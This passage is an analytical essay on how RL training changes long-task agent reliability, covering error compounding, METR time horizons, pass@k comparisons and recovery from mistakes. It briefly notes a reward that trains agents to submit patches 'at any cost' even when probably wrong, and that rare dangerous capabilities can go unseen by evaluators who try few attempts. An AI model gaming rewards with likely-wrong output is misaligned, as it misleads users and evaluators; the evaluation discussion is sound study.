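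Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns. A run counted as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contained no mistakes to condition on. Self-conditioning matters only on tasks where a mistake is tolerable or someone can repair it.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on each step until its first mistake, and a 10% chance on each step after that. It has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, the same as if the error rate stayed at 1%. But it makes 4.3 errors on average instead of 1, which leaves more to repair. If training cuts the initial error rate to 0.1%, the average falls to about 0.6. If training instead keeps the error rate at 1% even after a mistake, the average falls to 1.

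Averaged over all 100 steps, the model in this example is right 95.7% of the time. Putting that average into the horizon formula would predict a success rate of 1.2%, but the true rate is 37%. When errors cluster in the same runs, other runs are free of errors, so average per-step accuracy can make a model look much worse at long tasks than it is.

Restarting is also more useful when one error makes later errors more likely. A person who notices that a run has gone wrong can restart with a clean history, which helps a base model as well as a trained one. The program that solved the million-move Towers of Hanoi had a similar advantage at every step, because each request contained only the current position and the previous move. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that Gemma3-12B continued the task for longer when it saw only its most recent turns.

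That remedy works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* describes tests in which shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Those tests included keeping several account balances up to date, so the agents probably lost information they still needed.

In the same tests, per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Part of the fall may be carry-over, since a wrong balance makes later balances wrong even if the agent makes no new mistake. Still, the study's support for p^n is weaker than it first appears, because it compared p^n only with a straight line and a sudden cliff, and neither allows the failure rate to change gradually.

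A constant error rate per link also fits the study's tool-use results badly. Qwen2.5-72B reached a target eight links along a chain in 87% of trials, which would imply about 75% at sixteen links, but it reached only 13%. The data are noisy, though. A smaller Qwen model succeeded more often at sixteen links than at four, which no account of accumulating errors predicts.

### Recovering from a mistake

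If models can repair their mistakes, they complete long tasks more often than the formula predicts. The table compares two models on a twenty-step task, assuming that they repair a fixed share of their errors and that any unrepaired error causes the task to fail.

| Share of errors repaired | Success at 90% reliability per step | Success at 99% reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 82% |
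| Half | 36% | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 82% | 98% |

When both models can repair nine in ten errors, the difference between them shrinks from 70 percentage points to 16. The compounding argument therefore arguably exaggerates the value of sharper steps on tasks where mistakes are easy to notice and undo. The more reliable model still has a horizon about ten times as long, so the large difference reappears on longer tasks.

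Training could also improve a model's ability to recover from errors. If a model still gets 90% of steps right at first but learns to repair nine in ten of its errors, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%, the same gain as raising its per-step reliability to 99%. A single-step test that ends at the model's first answer would miss this improvement.

Telling a model to check its work isn't enough. When Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify the previous total before computing the next, Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of room for text sooner. Qwen3 models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

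### Whether reinforcement learning removes the effect

The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier answers in the history were wrong, even when all of them were. Their developers trained them to reason this way with reinforcement learning, so this result looks like evidence that such training can make errors more independent.

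Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why Qwen3 models don't self-condition when thinking is turned on. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim at the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or earlier turns may influence the model less because the program deletes its old reasoning from the history. The models do self-condition when thinking is turned off, so training can't have removed the tendency altogether and has at most taught them a way of working that avoids it.

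The models' written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which favours the second explanation. Gemma3-12B also improved without new training when it saw only recent turns, which favours the same explanation. But reinforcement learning may have been necessary in practice. When Sinha and colleagues asked models without this training to reason step by step and then deleted the old reasoning, the models stopped reasoning. When the old reasoning stayed in the history, self-conditioning persisted. No experiment here compares a model before and after reinforcement learning with everything else held fixed.

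The same problem affects the paper's most striking comparison. In a second version of the task, the model received many words at once and had to total them in one reply. Its score was the largest number of words it could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 failed within a few steps, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100.

R1 could write out its working and V3 could not, and models like V3 did much better when they were allowed to reason first. R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, so the whole difference between the two models should not be credited to reinforcement learning. A fair test would give both models the same room to reason and change only the reinforcement learning.

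Written reasoning seems to do something that extra samples can't. Sinha and colleagues tested Gemma3-12B with a majority vote that used about as many tokens as reasoning would have, and the vote helped only slightly, as one would expect from the limits of likelihood sharpening.

The best scores in September 2025 were 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's score would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. The companies have since replaced all four models.

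Newer models still have trouble with long sequences on at least some tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, can write code for working 3D scenes. On one of its tests, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell much less when the model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These results don't show how the models would do on the running sum, because coding scenes is a very different task and longer scenes may be harder in other ways.

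### How failure rates change with the length of a task

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, is another way to test whether errors are independent. The data come from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents complete tasks of different lengths. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to each agent's success rate (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

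Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. If so, the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which seemed close enough given the noise.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data. It gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

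P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the overall scale and the shape k describes how the failure rate changes along the way. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction, and put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

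Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate q, relative to the 50% horizon:

horizon at q / horizon at 50% = (ln(q) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

Halving the failure rate at every moment multiplies all of these horizons by 2^(1/k). The table lists this multiplier for several values of k. It includes 0.9 because *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

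| Shape k | 80% horizon, relative to 50% horizon | 99% horizon, relative to 50% horizon | Effect of halving the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 32% | 1/69 | 2 times longer |
| 0.9 | 28% | 1/110 | 2.2 times longer |
| 0.6 (most agents) | 15% | 1/1,160 | 3.2 times longer |
| 0.37 (humans) | 5% | 1/93,000 | 6.5 times longer |

If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks and k is 0.6, it reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes, compared with 19 minutes at a constant failure rate. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds. But it does better on long tasks, completing 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%.

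Halving the failure rate more than doubles the horizon because the extra minutes come late in the task, when failure is less likely. At k = 0.6, cutting the rate by about a third doubles the horizon. Halving it would exactly double every horizon only if the rate were constant, although the web version of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* states that this holds for any survival curve.

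On this reading, sharpening lengthens horizons more than the simple formula suggests, but models are also much further from doing long tasks reliably. Halving the failure rate multiplies the 99% horizon by the same factor of 3.2, but this only raises it from 3 seconds to about 10.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that the log-logistic curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, which is about a minute instead of 3 seconds for the agent in the example. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that nobody knows which is right. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor basis for predicting how long an agent can work at 99% reliability.

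### Tasks with a step the model cannot do

Of the ways a task can depart from the simple formula, a step that the model never gets right most clearly limits the argument for sharpening. Such steps also make the survival curves hard to interpret, because a mixture of easy and impossible tasks can look like a falling failure rate.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Its failure rate is constant within each kind, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours on the easy tasks and 10 minutes on the hard ones.

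| Length of task | Easy kind | Hard kind | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 50% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 2% | 47% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 0.02% | 44% |
| 4 hours | 76% | practically 0% | 38% |

At a constant failure rate, the one-hour result would imply 22% success at two hours and 5% at four. The agent does have the same chance of failing in every minute of a given task, but the combined success rate falls much more slowly than this, which makes the agent look safer the longer it works. By one hour, it has already failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all later failures are on the easy ones. If the hard tasks were impossible, the curve would flatten even sooner.

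The projections in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* have the same shape, with success falling from 42% on 8-step tasks to 24% on 100-step tasks. With a single constant per-step error rate, 42% success at 8 steps would imply about one in 50,000 at 100 steps, so the gentler decline presumably comes from averaging over models and tasks with different error rates.

Ord had warned about such mixtures in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows mathematically that a curve with a falling failure rate can come from tasks on which the rate is constant or even rises. In its simulation of tasks with constant failure rates but different difficulties, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, close to the value for real agents. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

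Running the same task twice provides better evidence. Two runs of a task carry twice the total risk of one. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed in both runs of a one-hour task about as often as in one run of a two-hour task. A single run with the same risk as the two one-hour runs would be longer than two hours if the rate falls during a task, and shorter if it rises.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies this test to METR's records and finds no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results point to a rising rate. GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs of a task about as often as it would succeed in a single run of a task only 1.2 times as long.

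This is one researcher's preprint, and its conclusion depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. In METR's second release, the evidence for a rising failure rate disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. The test also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If long tasks are also harder from the beginning, the failure rate could appear to rise even if it stays constant during each task.

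How much sharpening lengthens the 50% horizon depends on which interpretation is right. If agents become safer as they work, with k = 0.6, halving the failure rate makes the horizon 3.2 times longer. If every task has its own constant rate, halving all of them exactly doubles the horizon. If the preprint's typical estimates for the strongest models are right, the horizon grows only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. Longer tasks benefit in each case, but we can't yet tell by how much from these curves alone. None of these factors applies to a task with an impossible step, because sharpening can't halve its failure rate.

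Repeated runs can also help identify such tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites another analysis, which found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, compared with an estimate of about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the difference between success and failure therefore seems to come from the task. But an agent that fails a few repeated runs might still succeed once in a thousand attempts, so those failures can't prove that a step is impossible.

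### Human time and the number of steps

*Beyond pass@1*, a study from April 2026, measured how success varied with task length. It gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and recorded 23,392 attempts. Average pass@1 was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

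The study concludes that success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant error rate per step would predict. For example, Qwen3-30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks of 30 minutes to two hours required four times as many steps, a constant error rate would predict about 33% success on them, but the model achieved 22.2%. But this conclusion depends on the assumed number of steps. If task length is measured by human time instead, success falls much more slowly than a constant error rate would predict.

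The longest tasks take a person at least 24 times as long as the shortest. If DeepSeek-V3 had a constant failure rate per minute, its score would have fallen from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to about 17% or less on the longest, but it scored 79.8%. The failure rate can therefore appear to rise or fall in the same data, depending on how one measures length.

For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a person is a particularly poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Average partial-credit scores for programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These results are consistent with the number of steps mattering more than human time,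 though the programming steps may also have been harder.

The study attributes the fast decline to agents that persist in their mistakes, and notes that more agents failed before completing the first part of longer tasks. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But errors that build up over a task don't easily explain failures in the first part. These failures suggest that some long tasks are harder from the start, so a model would need to get better at the opening steps before greater reliability later could help.

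## Look for the effect in trained agents

An experiment could test whether improvements at each step compound over long tasks. Researchers would train a base model with reinforcement learning, then give both versions the same long tasks with the same tools, turns and tokens. If the improvements compound, then as tasks get longer, the trained model's lead should grow and the base model should need more attempts to match it. Comparing the two models' next moves from identical positions would show whether individual steps had improved.

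Hardly anyone has run this whole experiment. Most published agents mix reinforcement learning with other training, and very few studies report pass@k before and after training. Three studies come close, one on software engineering and two on smaller tasks that use tools.

### A software agent at each stage of training

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to fix real software issues. In each turn, the agent wrote one command, such as a search or an edit, and read its output. It finished by submitting a patch, which earned one point if it passed the tests. A penalty started after ten turns and grew to a full point at the turn limit. With a limit of 40 turns, a correct patch submitted after 25 turns earned half a point.

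Before the reinforcement learning, the group ran the original model ten times on each training issue and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that succeeded. This step, called rejection fine-tuning, uses no stronger teacher. It is close to conditioning on success, since the model learns only from its own correct attempts. Two stages of reinforcement learning followed, with limits of 40 and 80 turns. These are the percentages on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of GitHub issues:

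| Stage | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4 | 31.0 |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5 | 43.0 |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| After the second stage | 39.0 | 58.4 |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because the group tested both models with the same limit of 65,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 15.2 points and pass@10 by 11.6. On newer issues held out of training, it raised pass@1 from 22.5% to 36.5% and pass@10 from 45% to 55%. The final model had twice the token limit, which may account for part of its further gain. Much of the first gain came from formatting, since the original model often wrote commands that the program couldn't read.

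If training had only taught the agent to solve on its first attempt what it could already solve within ten, pass@10 would have stayed near 43%, but it rose by more than 11 points. The base model could still catch up with more attempts, since Yue and colleagues' base models did so only after tens or hundreds. Nobody has published this agent's curve at 256 attempts, which would take a lot of compute because each attempt runs for dozens of turns.

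Other before-and-after figures for software agents cover single attempts only, so they don't show whether coverage changed. Golubev and colleagues list two agents trained without a stronger teacher: DeepSWE-32B, which went from 23.0% to 42.2%, and SkyRL-Agent-14B, which went from 18.0% to 21.6%. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Because a peak is the best point on a noisy curve, it slightly overstates the gain. Except for SkyRL's, these gains are large enough to matter to anyone using the agents.

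### Whether the base agent catches up

The most thorough comparison comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on several interactive tasks and compared each trained model with its starting model, using the same prompts, turn limits and numbers of attempts. They don't list tokens among the things they held equal, so longer responses may explain part of the difference.

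In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it writes a program, sees which tests fail and tries again. BFCL tests whether it can call software tools correctly, and InterCode-SQL tests whether it can query a database. The table gives pass@8 for the smaller model before and after GRPO, first with all the turns and then with a quarter of them.

| Task (maximum turns) | Before, all turns | After, all turns | Before, quarter | After, quarter |
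|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 61.6 | 72.4 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 48.3 | 59.0 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| BFCL (24) | 26.4 | 30.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 33.5 | 46.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 |

With all the turns available, the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 128. The result also held for two other training algorithms and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with up to 50 turns. This differs from mathematics, where the curves cross, and is roughly what the compounding argument predicts. The models are small, however, and the curves could still cross beyond 128 attempts.

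With a quarter of the turns, the lead disappeared or reversed. On DeepCoder-MT, the larger model's pass@8 fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. Each turn in that benchmark is a complete program, so a short limit doesn't make any problem impossible. Training had made the models better at using many attempts in a row and worse at solving the problem quickly.

This trade-off seems to come from the training recipe. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training and told the model how many turns it had left, the smaller model scored 38.1% on DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. Both scores were higher than those of the starting model and the ordinary trained one.

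*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger pattern in a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search up to five times before answering. On questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first, training made the agent slightly less likely to succeed in a single attempt (pass@1 fell from 36.3% to 33.5%) but more likely to succeed at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64 rose from 77% to 81%).

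The gain at 64 attempts rests on very few questions. Out of 100, the trained agent solved five that the base agent never solved, and failed one that the base agent solved. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would turn up about 22% of the time. Questions that need two independent searches also split five to one, and a pooled split at least as lopsided as ten to two would turn up about 4% of the time. The gain is probably real, but it is weak support for the claim that the trained agent solves problems outside the base agent's reach "at any sampling budget", especially since the budget was 64 attempts.

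The comparison with supervised training is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 of the two-step questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse was true of one question. In 64 attempts per question, the reinforcement-trained agent used about 45 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 15 for the fine-tuned one. So reinforcement learning does not inevitably reduce variety.

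Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting. Training makes the model more likely to use the search strategies that more often lead to a correct answer, all of which the base model already uses. They still call the result an expansion of capability. Both descriptions can be right, as in the twenty-step task, because reweighting refers to the strategies and expansion refers to the number of questions solved within 64 attempts.

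### Better steps or better recovery

The twenty-step example assumed that training makes each step more reliable. Zhu and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it mostly didn't hold for their agents. They took positions from the middle of both models' attempts, sampled 16 next moves from each model, and scored the moves. In FrozenLake, the scores can be exact because a computer can work out the best possible continuation after any move. For DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of unit tests that the next program passed.

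The trained model had the better average move in only 42.8% of FrozenLake positions and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT positions. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.10. A low-scoring program can still be a sensible move if its failures reveal what is wrong, so the DeepCoder-MT results don't necessarily show that the trained model's moves were worse. This explanation doesn't apply to FrozenLake, where the score already takes into account everything that could follow a move.

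After a mistake, the result reversed and the trained model did better. Zhu and colleagues inserted errors into the attempts, by making a bad move in FrozenLake or having a weaker model damage the code, and then let both models continue. The trained model chose the better move in about two thirds of positions. It finished 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the base model, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, but the result was similar for 191 tool calls that had really failed. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

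So these agents got better at long tasks mainly by learning to repair errors. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since repairing errors can help as much as avoiding them. But skill at recovery doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as deleting the wrong file, and on this evidence ordinary training can leave the first move no better or slightly worse. This weakens the case for sharpening, which looked strongest for tasks with irreversible mistakes. Varying the turn limit during training did improve single steps, which suggests that the weakness can be fixed.

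Golubev and colleagues found a related problem with discarding attempts that exceed the length limit, which some groups do to make the reward less noisy. In their runs, these were often attempts in which the agent had got stuck in a loop. Discarding them removed the penalty for looping, so the agent could start to loop more often. Training has to include such failures for the agent to learn to recover from them.

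Zhu and colleagues also use likelihood to explain the lead at large k. On Terminal-Bench, the base model gave the trained model's actions an average log-probability about 2 nats lower than its own. That makes each action about seven times less likely, and a sequence of twenty actions about 10¹⁷ times less likely. This illustrates well how small local changes compound, but it explains coverage less well, because the base model can succeed without reproducing the trained model's exact actions. On BFCL, the two models' attempts were even further apart by the group's likelihood measure, yet their pass@8 differed by only 4 points.

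### What METR's horizons measure

Most people who believe that agents are getting better at long tasks rely on METR's time horizons, which don't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the tasks are in software, and the curve that METR fits to each agent's results can be written in terms of odds:

odds of success = (H / t)^β

where t is the time the task would take a human expert, H is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 1. Doubling the length of a task then halves the odds. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so it requires a task a quarter as long, and 95% requires one of about 3 minutes.

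METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A March 2026 correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

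METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks near that length. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. A claim that a model has a horizon of 30 or 60 hours on this test is therefore close to a guess.

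If β is 1 for both models, GPT-4 would succeed on 5.5% of one-hour tasks and GPT-5 on 78%. The odds of success grow by a factor of 61, less than half the factor of 148 in the earlier example of reward-directed reweighting. So a horizon sixty times longer doesn't prove that GPT-5 has abilities GPT-4 lacked altogether. It also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gain, because the two models differ in many other ways.

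### Horizons at eight attempts

One reader of Yue and colleagues' paper recalculated the horizons from METR's data with eight attempts per task. The check was informal and used METR's older figures, in which GPT-4's horizon was 5 minutes.

| | GPT-4 | o1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, one attempt | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 times |
| 50% horizon, eight attempts | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 times |

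If o1 had only learned to do on its first attempt what GPT-4 could do within eight, its single-attempt and eight-attempt horizons would both have been 24 minutes. Both could be longer if training also made rarer successes reliable, but the eight-attempt horizon should still grow much less, because GPT-4's eight-attempt result already includes many of the successes that training makes reliable. The reader expected the eight-attempt horizon to grow barely half as much as the single-attempt horizon if reinforcement learning alone were responsible. Instead, the two horizons grew by similar factors, and o1's single-attempt horizon was well beyond GPT-4's eight-attempt horizon.

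When errors compound over a task, sharper steps alone can make both horizons grow by nearly the same factor. For a 50% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, each attempt has to succeed 8.3% of the time. At a constant failure rate, an agent reaches 8.3% on tasks 3.6 times as long as those on which it reaches 50%. This multiplier doesn't depend on the failure rate, so halving the rate doubles both horizons. The multipliers in the table are 4.8 for GPT-4 and 3.9 for o1, not far from 3.6. The nearly equal growth counts against the idea that o1 only became reliable at tasks GPT-4 occasionally finished, but it could come from either sharper steps or new abilities.

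The check is weak evidence in any case. GPT-4 and o1 don't share a base model, so better pretraining could have raised both horizons. The check also used the models that led at one attempt, but different models may have led at eight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than o1 at eight attempts. Finally, eight attempts is far fewer than the hundreds that base models need to catch up in mathematics.

### What else could produce the gains

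A model's scaffold is the program that supplies its tools and instructions and controls what it sees. It can change a score as much as training does. In the before-and-after figures that Golubev and colleagues collected, untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scores from 6.4% to 14.3% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on who tested it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 11.4% in their set-up and 25.4% in another group's. A gain measured from the lower score looks much larger, even though the starting model is the same.

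Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can also raise scores about as much as reinforcement learning has for similar models. It took SWE-agent-LM-32B from 14.3% to 40.2%. The best agents often use both methods, so their final scores alone don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 61.4% for a 32-billion-parameter agent that had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, while daVinci-Dev-72B scores 58.5% with no reinforcement learning. The same comparison lists Kimi-Dev-72B at 48.6% with one scaffold and 60.4% with another scaffold and extra sampling.

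Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that many reported gains shrink when both models get the same budget and test conditions. They retested published models, mostly on mathematics. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3% to 31.5%. But several results rose on retesting, including one from 79.3% to 85.7% on AMC23. On a test as small as the AIME, random variation and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

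Averaging over 64 attempts doesn't inflate a score compared with a single attempt, so one of their explanations for the gaps they found is wrong. The average has the same expected value and is only less noisy. The inflation they are worried about comes from reporting pass@k for the trained model while giving the base model fewer attempts. Differences in prompts and test versions are a more likely cause of the gaps.

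Tu and colleagues' audit for contamination, meaning test problems that were in the training data, bears more directly on the sharpening debate. They showed models only the first 80% of a problem's text and checked whether they could still produce the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58% of MATH-500 and 52.5% of AMC23, but for none of AIME 2025, which is newer. Part of that gap may be because AIME problems are harder, but the 58% on MATH-500 is hard to explain without memorization.

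Many of the experiments on sharpening used Qwen models and MATH-500. If a base model has seen the answers, its high coverage and the trained model's gain both partly reflect recall, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Tests of agents have the same problem because public software issues usually have public fixes, so tests on newer issues are more valuable.

When a model's success rate rises, how often it gives up can also change. On one test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both models answered (34.6% against 27.5%), so the improvement didn't come only from guessing more often. Golubev and colleagues warn that their reward trains an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is probably wrong. Someone using the agent at work would have to read those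 patches, even though a benchmark doesn't penalize them.

### From tests to real work

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

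If successes include tasks where a person stepped in, the unaided success rate is less than half the overall rate. Each intervention also shortens the stretch of work the agent must get right alone. Two well-placed corrections could split an eight-hour task into three parts of less than three hours each, which is far easier than eight hours without help. The figure measures supervised work, though the agents may still save their users a great deal of time.

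In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat during a period when benchmark scores kept rising. This is one person's reading of a chart, and people may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold the success rate down even if the agents were getting much better.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who were best placed to judge the work, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the idea that agents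 have become dependable first where a program can check the work. Running code shows whether it fails, but no unit test can show whether an experiment answers the research question.

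## Find where the base model's limits still bind

Even if RLVR can only turn a model's occasional successes into reliable ones, current methods are far from doing that completely. Yue and colleagues measured the shortfall as the sampling-efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. On held-out competition problems, the gap was 43.9 points for GRPO and 42.6 for RLOO, the best of the six algorithms they tested. The base model solved 69.1% of these problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the GRPO model solved only about 25% on a single attempt.

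A perfect sharpening method could therefore almost triple the trained model's score without solving any problem the base model missed. This somewhat overstates the room for improvement, because some of the base model's successes are lucky guesses that training shouldn't reinforce. The gap also depends on k, the number of attempts, and would probably be larger at 1,024 than at 256.

GRPO closed much of the gap between its pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 on the problems it trained on. By step 450, it was within 25 points on those problems but still 41 points behind on held-out ones. So GRPO can make rare successes more reliable on problems it trains on repeatedly, but much less of that reliability carries over to new problems. More varied training problems might help more than a better algorithm, although the experiment didn't test this.

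### What a rare success warns of

The gap matters to anyone who evaluates a model before its developer has finished training it. Suppose a base model exploits a security flaw in one attempt out of 200. An evaluator who tries once will almost certainly see a failure and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. If training then multiplies the odds of success by 148, as in the earlier example, the model will succeed 43% of the time.

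A long run of failures doesn't rule out a success rate that training could raise substantially. After n failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 256 failures, that upper limit is 1.2%, which the same training would raise to 64%. To be equally confident that the trained model would succeed less than 10% of the time, an evaluator would need about 4,000 failures in a row from the base model. The factor of 148 is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why evaluators should report how many attempts they made.

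The warning applies to knowledge as well as reasoning, because a base model that answers a factual question wrongly once may still contain the right answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used three sets of factual questions to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were well ahead at up to 64 attempts, but their lead narrowed as the number approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly made facts already stored in the model easier to retrieve.

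Several groups have tested whether success over many attempts predicts the results of later training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using pass@k at large k to choose which fine-tuned model to train further with reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after training. This is weak support by itself, since a better model is likely to stay better after the same training.

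*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a more demanding test on models that control robots. Among versions with a similar pass@1, those with a higher pass@k at large k did better after further training. But pass@k didn't rank all the versions correctly. On some tasks, a much earlier version with a lower pass@1 overtook a later one after both received enough further training.

These forecasts predict average scores, but an evaluator often cares about one particular task. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied individual maths problems, using 18 trained versions of two small base models. It included only problems that the base model solved in up to about 10% of attempts, and examined which ones the models solved more often after training. Different groups' training runs tended to raise success rates on the same problems, consistently enough that a perfect forecast could have reached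 a correlation of about 0.9 with the average improvement.

The base model's own success rate had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.29. A larger model's success rate on the same problems had correlations of 0.52 and 0.45, but even the best forecasts from before training explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation. The best predictor of a new run was an existing trained version of the same base model. Its improvements had an average correlation of 0.52 with the new run's for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the base model itself.

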